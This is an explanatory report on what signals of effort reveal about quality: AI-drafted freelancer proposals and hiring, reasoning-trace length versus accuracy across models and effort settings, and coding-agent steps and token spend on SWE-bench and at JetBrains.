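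Field experiments outside the platform had similar results. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in standardized parts of the letter that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves. Employers on Freelancer.com had no reliable way to act on such a preference.

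### Time spent on the tool's draft

Workers could still put effort into a proposal by editing the tool's draft. Cui and colleagues measured editing time from when a worker clicked on the tool to when they submitted the proposal. Workers submitted over 75% of these AI-drafted proposals within a minute. Those who had written more tailored proposals before the launch tended to spend longer on the tool's drafts.

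When a worker spent about 3.2 minutes (one standard deviation) longer on a draft than they usually did, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference relative to the average of 0.44% for proposals written with the tool. The chance of a callback was 0.64 points higher, relative to an average of 6.2%.

This is an association, and Cui and colleagues warn against reading it as cause and effect. Comparing each worker with themselves rules out the explanation that better workers edit more, but a worker may edit more when a job suits them well. An employer might then have hired them even if they had sent the draft unchanged. The outcome is also a job offer rather than a finished job, so even a causal effect would show only that editing helps workers win jobs.

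Galdin and Silbert's finding makes it harder to explain why edited proposals win more offers. If spending longer on the tool's drafts goes with slightly less tailoring, more tailoring is probably not the reason. Perhaps employers respond to something that neither team measured, such as a sensible question about the job. But the two teams began timing at different moments and studied different periods, so the results may not describe the same behavior.

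### Whether employers hired less able workers

To separate the effect of losing the signal in proposals from AI's other effects on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT and then simulated a version in which proposals carry no information. In that version, workers compete only on price, and employers judge ability only from visible traits such as reputation and country.

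In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5%. Employers as a group come out slightly ahead, because the lower pay makes up for the weaker workers. Nobody has observed this shift among real hires.

The direction of the result isn't surprising, since employers who can't recognize ability will hire fewer able workers. Its size depends on the model's estimates, particularly that abler workers tend to need higher pay and so lose out when employers choose on price. Galdin and Silbert infer the pay workers need from their bids, and the model implies that over a quarter of workers would pay to get a job. They attribute this to workers bidding low to build a reputation, a motive the model leaves out.

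The simulation is also more extreme than what happened. In 2024, employers still valued tailoring at more than half of its earlier dollar value. They didn't obviously start choosing on price either, since the lowest bidder won 24% of filled jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterward. But the number of applications per job had more than doubled by then, which makes the two shares hard to compare.

Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project in the five months after the launch. Average bids and average winning bids were also stable. Most of this doesn't contradict the simulation, because the simulated share of jobs that end in a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, and Cui and colleagues didn't measure the ability of the people hired.

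A real decline in hires' ability might barely show in completion rates. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 hires come from the top fifth of ability, 55 from the middle and 15 from the bottom fifth, and these groups complete 90%, 80% and 70% of their jobs. The simulated shift would leave about 24 from the top, 59 from the middle and 17 from the bottom. Overall completion would fall from 81.5% to 80.7%, which would be very hard to see in a weekly chart.

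The two studies really differ on pay, because a 5% fall in winning bids should be easier to notice. They probably differ because the real change was only partial. In Cui and colleagues' data, workers wrote about 17% of proposals with the tool, and proposals still had some influence on callbacks. Their result is good evidence that the market didn't break down within five months, but weak evidence that employers kept hiring equally able people.

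In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) use a model of screening to show that applicants' access to generative AI can increase an evaluator's mistakes but can also decrease them. On a site where many applicants write in a second language, for example, AI might help evaluators recognize good programmers whose awkward proposals had been hiding their ability.

### What reputation can replace

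Reputation came to matter more as tailoring lost influence. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%, with no significant change for job offers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the dollar value of a better reputation rose by about two-thirds. Some of this shift may be unintentional, because the platform lists applicants largely in order of reputation. An employer who stops trusting proposals and reads less far down the list will therefore favor applicants with better reputations.

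Reputation may be a poor substitute for the information that proposals used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible traits, including reputation, country and speed of response, explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability, so workers who share those traits still differ in ability almost as much as workers in general.

But "ability" has a narrow meaning in this estimate. The model estimates it from how much effort workers put into their proposals, assuming that abler people find such effort easier. It can't separate other skills that go with a good reputation from employers' tastes. Reputation did predict how jobs turned out. A rough calculation from Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggests that, before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation was associated with about an 8-percentage-point higher chance of five-star completion, compared with about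 5 points for tailoring. In 2024, the figure for reputation was still about 7 points.

Reputation is a useful cue, but it doesn't replace the information employers used to get from tailored proposals about which of two workers with similar records is better suited to the job. It also doesn't help people without a record. In the simulation, employers hire newcomers about 7% less often and workers with the highest reputations about 2% more often. Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest, which would let a newcomer show the employer some actual work.

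## Reasoning length and correct answers

Many language models now write out their working before they answer. In this text, called a reasoning trace, they try an approach, check it and sometimes drop it for another. Writing the trace takes test-time computation, which is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. Users can often choose how much the model uses through an effort setting, which may range from "none" or "low" to "max".

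A long reasoning trace looks like hard work, so a rater may trust the answer more. Whether that is sensible depends on what the rater is comparing. The comparison could be between one model at two effort settings, different models on the same problems, or long and short traces from one model's repeated attempts at the same problem. These comparisons give different results, and people easily use evidence from one to support a claim about another.

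### Raising the effort setting

The best evidence that more reasoning helps comes from running one model on the same problems at different settings. Because the problems stay the same, differences in difficulty can't explain a higher score. ARC Prize, the foundation that publishes the ARC-AGI tests, has made this comparison with several models from 2026. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026), on an xAI model; *Claude Opus 5* (2026), on an Anthropic model; and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

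| Score in percent | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, ARC-AGI-1 | – | 74.8 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Grok 4.6, ARC-AGI-2 | – | 27.6 | 61.3 | 65.1 | 67.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-1 | – | – | – | 97.5 | – | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | – | – | – | 88.3 | – | 90.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, keeping only its own notes | 35.2 | 17.5 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 59.3 | 62.7 |
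| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, keeping its earlier reasoning | 96.7 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.6 |

Grok 4.6's ARC-AGI-2 score more than doubled between low and medium effort, and that step accounts for 85% of the gain between low and extra-high. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, its score stopped rising at medium. Higher scores were possible, since ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models at 98.5% by November 2026. Grok 4.6 seems to have run out of puzzles it could solve by reasoning for longer. In the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize describes this kind of leveling off as typical.

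ARC Prize also publishes Grok 4.6's result on each of 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The model failed roughly a quarter of them at every setting. At extra-high effort, it also failed about a dozen that it had solved at a lower setting. So a higher average score doesn't mean a better answer to every question, although these reversals may be luck because ARC Prize lists only one result per task at each setting.

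The gains from higher effort settings can also be small on professional tasks. Agents' Last Exam tests models on long tasks of this kind in 55 fields. OpenAI's figures imply that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 at its best and 51.9 at medium effort.

GPT-6 Astra's score did not rise steadily with reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Its score there rose by 45 points between low and max effort, the largest gain in the table, but its score with no reasoning effort was twice its score at low effort. The max run scored highest and cost the least of the six, at about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning effort cost almost $50,000. A plausible reason is that a model that has understood a game needs fewer moves to finish it, so more reasoning per move can reduce the total work.

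The effort setting made little difference when ARC Prize used its Provider Adapter harness, in which the model keeps its earlier reasoning between requests. In the Standard harness, some of the extra effort probably went into repeating earlier reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that in the company's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, keeping the reasoning and condensing long histories gave about three times the score with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support the general point.

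### Different models on the same problems

How many tokens a model writes depends partly on how verbose it tends to be. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of problems in which the model reads a series of updates about several people and then answers a question about one of them. OpenAI's o4-mini got 76% right with an average of 6,232 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75% right with 14,416. More tokens sometimes went with higher accuracy (GPT-5 scored 92% with 6,897 tokens, for example, and o3 scored 89% with 5,869), but a rater couldn't have relied on token counts to judge accuracy.

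Some problems need more reasoning than others, so Kaiser and colleagues also divided each trace's length by the amount of work its problem required. Model averages varied about ninefold, from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit of work. They then ranked 14 openly available models by wordiness and by accuracy on four tests. The wordiness rankings stayed fairly similar from test to test, with a median rank correlation of 0.73, compared with only 0.34 for accuracy. These figures are imprecise because the sample of models is so small, but they suggest that a model's wordiness is more stable across tests than its accuracy.

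A long trace can also fail because it runs out of tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished, but it often reached the limit of 32,768 tokens for the question and answer together. Kaiser and colleagues count those runs as failures to complete, separately from finished but wrong answers. A rater who sees a long trace with no proper conclusion should suspect the token limit before faulty reasoning.

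Newer models vary in the same way. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort used about 15,000 output tokens per task on its tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all used more tokens at their highest or high settings but scored lower.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same grid puzzles, such as Sudoku-like number placement, at four levels of difficulty. They used 21 kinds of puzzle, with five examples of each at every level. This lets us compare results across both models and difficulty levels.

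| | Easiest level: accuracy, tokens | Hardest level: accuracy, tokens | All levels: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8%, 4,154 | 5.7%, 19,862 | 54.3%, 12,867 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5%, 10,257 | 0%, 23,609 | 33.8%, 19,001 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1%, 7,695 | 0%, 36,787 | 43.8%, 23,038 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1%, 10,602 | 1.0%, 61,307 | 43.8%, 36,343 |

GPT-5 solved the most puzzles and wrote the least. Kimi K2 wrote 58% more than DeepSeek V3.2 but solved the same share. Every model wrote far more on the hardest puzzles than on the easiest and solved almost none of the hardest, as expected from the link with difficulty.

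### What the extra tokens contain

Berdoz and colleagues also studied how the claims in a reasoning trace depend on one another. For a puzzle called Tents, they used language models to pick out each claim in a trace, such as what a particular square contains, and link it to the earlier claims it followed from. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. The result is a graph of the argument, with arrows from premises to conclusions.

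Their measure of reasoning efficiency asks how far the argument concentrates on a few claims. They start with equal weight on every claim that has no premises and let the weight flow along the arrows, splitting it equally wherever an argument branches. Then they calculate the entropy H of the weights, which is high when many claims share the weight and low when a few claims hold most of it. With V claims in the trace and C claims in the shortest full statement of the solution, efficiency is

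(log V − H) / (log V − log C).

Suppose a hypothetical trace has 400 claims and its solution needs only 20. If the weight is spread evenly over all 400, H equals log 400 and the efficiency is 0. The efficiency rises to about 0.54 if the weight is spread evenly over 80 claims, and to 1 if it is spread evenly over 20. Two traces of the same length can therefore both reach the right solution even though one is much more direct than the other.

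Efficiency was essentially unrelated to the number of tokens (r = −0.05, where r runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relation). A second calculation in the same study gave r = −0.12, which is still small. Longer traces did contain more checking relative to the reasoning that supported the solution (r = 0.53), so a rater who treats length as a sign of thoroughness is partly right. But these models had solved the puzzles, so they were often checking claims that were already correct.

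Berdoz and colleagues found that the number of tokens in a trace correlated negatively with the share of its claims that were correct (r = −0.576). They attribute this largely to difficulty, because harder puzzles produce both longer traces and larger, more spread-out arguments. Since the traces in this analysis came from solved puzzles, the correlation isn't evidence that long traces end in wrong answers. It also covers only open models on one kind of puzzle, and the language models that mapped the arguments made mistakes. When the researchers checked 200 of the links by hand, 75.5% were fully correct.

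### Long and short traces by one model

Testing whether length helps a rater choose between two answers to the same question requires repeated attempts by one model. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, collected 25 traces per question from open models on three mathematics competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They didn't tell the models how long to reason, so the traces varied in length on their own.

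Chen and colleagues also tested a measure of effort based on what happens inside the model as it chooses each token, rather than on how much it writes. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. The researchers applied the same conversion to each earlier layer's output to get the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there.

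They compare each of these early predictions with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A token's prediction settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. If that layer is at least 85% of the way through the model's layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model), the token is a "deep-thinking token". The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the trace, so if 900 of 6,000 tokens settle late, the ratio is 15%.

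In one of their examples, words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while the number after an equals sign settles late. This fits the idea that late settling marks the places where the model has something to work out. One weakness of the definition is that it counts a prediction as settled early if it comes close to the final one in an early layer, moves away and then returns, although the model has arguably done more revising.

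Chen and colleagues sorted the traces by each measure into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and correlated the measure with the share of correct answers in each group. The table shows the average correlation over the four tests, calculated from their results. GPT-OSS is a family of open models from OpenAI.

| Model and effort setting | Length and accuracy | Deep-thinking ratio and accuracy |
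|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | +0.47 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | −0.54 | +0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | −0.91 | +0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | −0.65 | +0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | −0.77 | +0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | −0.63 | +0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | −0.94 | +0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | −0.78 | +0.48 |
| All | −0.59 | +0.69 |

Trace length correlated negatively with accuracy in 29 of the 32 combinations of model, setting and test. All three exceptions came from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where a longer trace may mean that the model did the reasoning a hard question required.

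Each of these correlations is calculated from only five averages, so it makes length look like a better predictor of whether an answer is correct than it is. If the five groups were 52%, 51%, 50%, 49% and 48% correct, the correlation with length could be a perfect −1, but a rater could learn almost nothing about any one answer from its length. The groups may also mix easy and hard questions, in which case difficulty explains part of the result here too.

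The deep-thinking ratio does better than length, but only modestly better than a rule of preferring the shorter trace. The ratio's average correlation is +0.69, against +0.59 for the rule, and the rule has the higher correlation in 12 of the 32 combinations. Chen and colleagues object that preferring short traces merely reverses an observed pattern and doesn't measure effort. The objection is fair if the aim is to understand reasoning, but it matters less to a rater who only wants to know which answer to trust.

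They also compared short and long answers to the same question. They drew 48 answers to each question, then compared a majority vote among the shortest half with a majority vote among the longest half. The shortest half did better for both models on all four tests, by 0.1 to 10.6 percentage points and about 3 on average. An AIME year has only 30 questions, so 3 points there is about one question. The difference is often too small to be much use when comparing a single pair of answers.

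In the same experiment, voting among the half of the traces with the highest deep-thinking ratios always did at least as well as voting among the shortest half. The first 50 tokens of each trace, roughly a sentence or two, were enough to calculate the ratio. On AIME 2025, this gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 94.0% with whole traces, which averaged about 6,400 tokens. If the opening is as informative as the whole trace, the ratio probably isn't measuring how much work went into the answer. It may reflect whether the model started with a promising approach.

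*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens differently and finds the opposite correlation. Two models predict each token of the same trace, and the paper counts the tokens on which they strongly disagree. Accuracy fell almost steadily as that count rose. The paper's simplest confidence score falls from 95% for a trace with no such tokens to 5% for a trace with ten or more. So signs of difficulty within a trace can count for or against an answer, depending on whether they show one model revising its prediction or two models disagreeing. Most users can't compute either measure. The deep-thinking ratio requires access to a model's layers, and the disagreement count requires running at least one other model on the full trace, which companies with closed models usually don't disclose.

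### When more reasoning makes answers worse

A higher effort setting can raise scores even if longer traces at a fixed setting are more often wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 60% of answers right at low effort and 80% at high effort, and that at high effort the shorter half of its traces are right 90% of the time and the longer half 70%. Raising the setting was worthwhile, since even the longer high-effort traces are right more often than the low-effort average. But a rater who sees an unusually long trace at high effort should still be less confident in the answer than one who sees a short trace at the same setting.

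Some researchers make the stronger claim that too much reasoning can make a model fail at a problem it could have solved, which they call overthinking. According to Chen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy follows an "inverted U" as reasoning gets longer, first rising and then falling, partly because errors accumulate. Gema and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning lowers accuracy across a range of tasks, particularly when a model is prone to distraction. They call this inverse scaling.

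A simple model shows how accumulating errors could produce the inverted U. Suppose each step of reasoning has a 20% chance of finding the solution if earlier steps haven't, and a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that ruins the answer. After n steps, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.98ⁿ. That is 61% after 5 steps, peaks at 73% after 11 and falls to 45% after 40. On a harder problem, where each step has only a 5% chance of finding the solution, the peak comes after 25 steps and is only 44%. Stopping at 11 steps would lower that to 35%. The best length for one problem can therefore be too long or too short for another, and the harder problem fails more often even though it gets a longer trace.

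The GPT-OSS-120B results fit this pattern, since longer traces did better at low effort and worse at medium and high. GPT-OSS-20B's longer traces did worse at every setting. It may already have been past its peak at low effort, or the effect of difficulty may have outweighed any others.

In the 2026 results by effort setting, scores leveled off without a sustained fall. Grok 4.6 lost half a point on ARC-AGI-1 after medium effort, and GPT-6 Astra lost about a point and a half after high effort when it kept its earlier reasoning. Differences that small could be chance. Astra's 18-point drop between no effort and low effort is harder to attribute to chance, but its score rose at every later setting. So these newer models don't seem to overthink badly on ARC-AGI. This is weak evidence about the tasks where Gema and colleagues found inverse scaling, because ARC-AGI puzzles and games aren't designed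 to distract a model with irrelevant detail.

A short trace can be a bad sign too. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), cited by Berdoz and colleagues, found that models reasoned less as puzzles became too hard for them. In the grid puzzles, Qwen3 235B wrote only about 2% more at the hardest level than at the level below it, while its accuracy fell from 21% to zero. A rater who judged difficulty by trace length would have greatly underestimated how much harder the last level was for the model.

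### What a rater can infer from length

If a rater knows that a model answered the same hard question at low and medium effort, they have good reason to prefer the medium-effort answer. The expected gain from high to max effort is usually small, and on an easy question the setting may not matter at all. The length of the finished trace is weaker evidence than the effort setting, because the user chose the setting before the model saw the problem, while the length also depends on how the attempt went.

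Raw token counts are nearly useless for comparing answers from different models, since one model may write several times as much as another for the same work. If one supplier report has a trace of 6,000 tokens and the other has 14,000, the rater first needs to know how much each model normally writes about company accounts. A trace of 14,000 tokens is normal for a model that usually writes that much, but if the model usually writes 5,000, it has probably run into a problem, such as two sets of figures that don't agree.

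When one model produces several reasoning traces for the same question at the same setting, the shorter ones are somewhat more likely to be right, at least on mathematics and science questions at medium or high effort. A rater can use length to choose between two answers that look equally good, but should ignore it after finding an error in the shorter one. When there is only one trace and it is much longer than usual, it makes sense to spend more time checking the answer, because the length doesn't show whether the model overcame whatever difficulty it had.

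## Steps, tool calls and token spend in software work

A coding agent fixes a bug by reading files, editing them and running tests, and its trajectory records each step. Managers see another sign of effort on the bill, which shows how many tokens each engineer's agents have used. Software is a good place to check whether these signs predict quality, because tests can often show whether a fix works, although benchmark tests have flaws.

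### Long runs and failed runs

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that attempted it. Each agent is a language model plus a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and passes back the results. Nearly all the agents attempted every task once.

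For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112% on average. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) had already reported longer failures in three agents. So a user who knows only that an agent took unusually long over a bug has some reason to worry.

How much reason a long run gives to suspect failure depends on the agent. The last column of the table converts Mehtiyev and Assunção's effect sizes into the pairwise measure of cue validity that Gigerenzer and his colleagues use. For pairs of one failed and one successful run by the same agent, it gives the share in which the failed run is longer, counting ties as half.

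| Framework and model | Tasks solved | Extra steps in failed runs | Pairs in which the failed run is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 30.5% | 72% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 14.0% | 62% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 17.5% | 65% |
| SWE-agent, LM-32B | 40.2% | 111.9% | 78% |
| Skywork, Qwen 32B | 38.1% | 18.9% | 59% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 | 22.6% | 59.9% | 75% |

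A coin toss would score 50%, so length does predict failure, but not very well. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so at least part of the link between length and failure comes from task difficulty, as in the invented table of easy and hard runs.

To control for task difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task. Every agent solved the same 29 tasks, and no agent solved another 55. On the remaining 416, some agents succeeded and others failed. Successful runs on these 416 tasks averaged 44.0 steps, and failed runs averaged 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks, or 63%.

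Each agent ran each task only once, so the successful and failed runs on any task come from different agents. Longer successful runs therefore don't show that persistence helps, even after controlling for task difficulty. Suppose a strong agent takes 50 steps on every task and solves 80% of them, while a weak one takes 35 steps and solves 30%. If both attempt the same 100 tasks, their 110 successful runs average about 46 steps and their 90 failed runs about 38. The successful runs are longer even if neither agent would gain anything from an extra step.

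Comparing one agent's runs across tasks mixes the effect of effort with that of task difficulty, and comparing different agents on one task mixes it with that of ability. Neither comparison can show whether an agent would have done better on a given bug by working longer.

Two runs of about the same length can also differ greatly in how the agent works and whether it succeeds. One task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, needs a one-line fix to a function that loses decimal precision when it formats numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 both attempted it using the SWE-agent framework, taking 37 and 36 steps respectively. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task. It looked through the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times before submitting. GPT-4 failed after finding the right file but editing it over and over, which produced 28 syntax errors, and it never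 ran the project's tests.

### What the agents did with their steps

Mehtiyev and Assunção labeled each step by the agent's action and its result, so a clean edit has a different label from one that caused a syntax error. They then used rank correlations to compare the agents' habits with how many tasks each agent solved.

Agents that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (+0.68), and agents that used more of their first ten steps for editing solved fewer (−0.78). An agent running Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while one running Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit around the ninth step and solved nearly 80%.

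The share of steps an agent used for validation, such as running tests, also correlated with success (+0.50). But the Trae framework, running the Doubao model, used only 0.1% of its steps for validation and still solved 78.5% of the tasks, the second-best result of the 19. A rater who required tests would have rejected its work. GPT-4 in SWE-agent used 13% of its steps for validation and solved 23%.

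These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 19 agents, several of which share a model. By a rough calculation, the true correlation for validation could lie anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also compare agents' averages, which limits what a rater can infer from a single run. They suggest that a monitoring system could watch the opening steps and flag runs that start editing too early. But they found that agents barely change their habits from task to task. The agent running Claude 3 Opus edited immediately whether the fix was simple or complex, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step nine or ten on both. If an agent always reads first, reading first can't distinguish its good runs from its bad ones. The opening steps may mostly help a rater recognize what kind of agent did the work, and a rater who knows the agent's name could look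 up its success rate instead.

It is also unclear whether making a weak agent read first would improve it much. Which tasks an agent solved depended more on its model than on its framework, and newer models may read more and solve more for the same underlying reason. Comparing frameworks provides some evidence, because they give their models different instructions. SWE-agent's instructions are about 350 characters long, while OpenHands' are about 5,600 and set out an eight-phase workflow. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by 19 percentage points but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 4. The newer model did nearly the same amount of validation in both frameworks, at about 18 and 20 actions per run. The frameworks also differ in their tools, so the older model's gain may not have come from the instructions.

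An agent can also spend too long reading. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe how an agent called Prometheus tried to fix a code checker that wasn't skipping the files it was set to ignore. Prometheus correctly worked out that the program filtered its files too late, but then kept reading about how the program handles its settings until it hit a limit, and it never wrote a fix.

Failures are hardest for a rater to spot when the agent works sensibly but makes the wrong change. Twelve of the tasks that no agent solved need at most ten changed lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' runs on these tasks. The agents found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the twelve, and their fixes passed the tests they ran themselves. But most of the fixes treated a symptom or changed too much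 or too little.

One of the twelve involves a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, that doubles a figure's resolution every time someone saves and reloads it on certain screens. The correct fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent took 61 steps and edited four files, trying to stop the display code from doubling the value. A rater reading that trajectory would have found plenty of work that looked competent.

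Agents used only slightly more computation on the tasks that none of them solved. These 55 tasks took 12.4% of all the computation, or about 15% more per task than the rest, so a rater usually couldn't have identified them by run length.

### Repeated runs of one model on one task

To isolate effort, a researcher would want the same model to attempt the same task several times. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task, always with the OpenHands framework. Differences between one model's four runs on the same bug can't come from the difficulty of the task or the ability of the model.

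The four runs could still differ up to 30-fold in tokens, though the most expensive typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports similar variation for a different model, run 15 times at each setting. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34 in either direction, which would make the most expensive of four runs cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest.

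Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each task by cost and compared how often each rank succeeded. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second-cheapest and then leveled off. When they counted only output tokens, accuracy fell among the most expensive runs. A rater choosing among the three more expensive runs would therefore have gained nothing by preferring the one that cost more.

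This differs a little from the results for reasoning traces on mathematics and science questions, where the shortest half of a model's answers did better than the longest half. A plausible reason is that an agent can save tokens by skipping a necessary step, such as reading a file, whereas a short mathematical trace often means the model found the solution early.

Some of the extra tokens in expensive runs went to repeated work. Agents in these runs were much more likely to reopen or re-edit files. Some of this is normal, since programmers also return to a file after a test fails. But Bai and colleagues regard much of it as inefficient searching, and it resembles the imagined agent that tried the same broken page ninety times while investigating a supplier. A rater who can open the trajectory should count how many different files or pages the agent read. This count is quick to make and harder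 to inflate by accident than the number of calls.

Even repeated runs aren't an experiment on effort, because nobody assigned some of them to be longer. An agent that misunderstands a bug early will probably need more steps and be more likely to fail. The extra steps didn't cause the failure, and in some runs they may have helped the agent reach a correct fix. As with reasoning traces, the result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a higher effort setting can raise scores. It also doesn't mean a user could cap every run at the second-cheapest cost without losing correct fixes.

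Comparing token counts also leads a rater to overestimate how much more work a longer run contains. In OpenHands, as Bai and colleagues ran it, the model receives the whole history of the run again at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to that history. The total after 20 steps is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens. After 40 steps it is 1,640,000, almost four times as many tokens for twice as many steps.

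Comparing models by effort is no more reliable here than it was for reasoning traces. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens of the eight models and had the lowest accuracy. The models ranked much the same by token use on 230 tasks that all of them solved and on 100 that all of them failed, so harder tasks alone don't explain why some models used more.

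The models differed in how they behaved when stuck. GPT-5 used under 500,000 more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues think that models lack a reliable way to recognize when they can't solve a task. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a similar pattern in OpenHands, where the failed run was the longer one in about 69% of pairs for Kimi-K2 and 62% for GPT-5.

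To decide whether a run was unusually long, a rater needs to know roughly what is normal for the task, which is hard to know in advance. Human estimates of how long a bug should take to fix are only weakly related to the number of tokens agents use. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The agents weren't much better at forecasting their own token use. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict it, the predictions were usually too low and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

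Running a task once makes its cost easier to predict. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* combined a single run, costing about eleven cents, with cost patterns from other tasks to predict what the task would cost at other settings and with other descriptions. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without that run.

The same experiments give another reason to be careful about comparing people by token use. Replacing a full task description with a short statement of what the user wanted raised the cost by about 30% on average, and by 115% on one task, without a measurable change in the success rate. If two engineers give the same agent the same bug, the one who writes vaguer instructions may appear to get more work out of it.

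### Token spend as a measure of engineers

In the first half of 2026, some technology executives started treating heavy token use as a sign of a good engineer. People called using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*. Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens, so it has an interest in engineers using more of them.

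In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. An internal system recorded the tokens in every call to a coding agent. The researchers matched these records to the commits (sets of changes saved to a project's shared history) of 404 engineers over five weeks in June, July and August 2026.

One study compared each engineer's own weeks, so that differences between engineers in skill or job couldn't affect the result. When an engineer spent twice as many tokens in a week, they made only about 10% more commits, with a 95% interval from 2% to 25%. A week with twice the usual number of commits used about 20% more tokens. If spending rose in proportion to output, both figures would be 100%.

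Comparing engineers with each other gives a similar result, with those who spent twice as much making about 8% more commits. Extrapolating to ten times the spending implies about 30% more commits when comparing different engineers and 35% more when comparing one engineer's weeks. Agarwal and colleagues note that other companies' data show similarly small returns. At one business that told its engineers to double the number of changes they merged, the number roughly doubled, but spending rose at least 20-fold.

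Token use varied widely between weeks with similar output. The researchers sorted all the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Depending on the group, a week at the 90th percentile of token use consumed between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. A manager who knew only that one engineer had used fifty times as many tokens as another could not have told which had made more commits.

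Differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly token use, and the same people tended to be the heavy users throughout. Commits and other measures of coding output predicted 38% of the variation between engineers but only 13% of the variation from week to week. Role and team were not useful predictors. At the same number of commits, engineers used about 45% more tokens in weeks when they used only a newly released model than in weeks when they didn't use it. Switching models could therefore raise an engineer's place in a token ranking.

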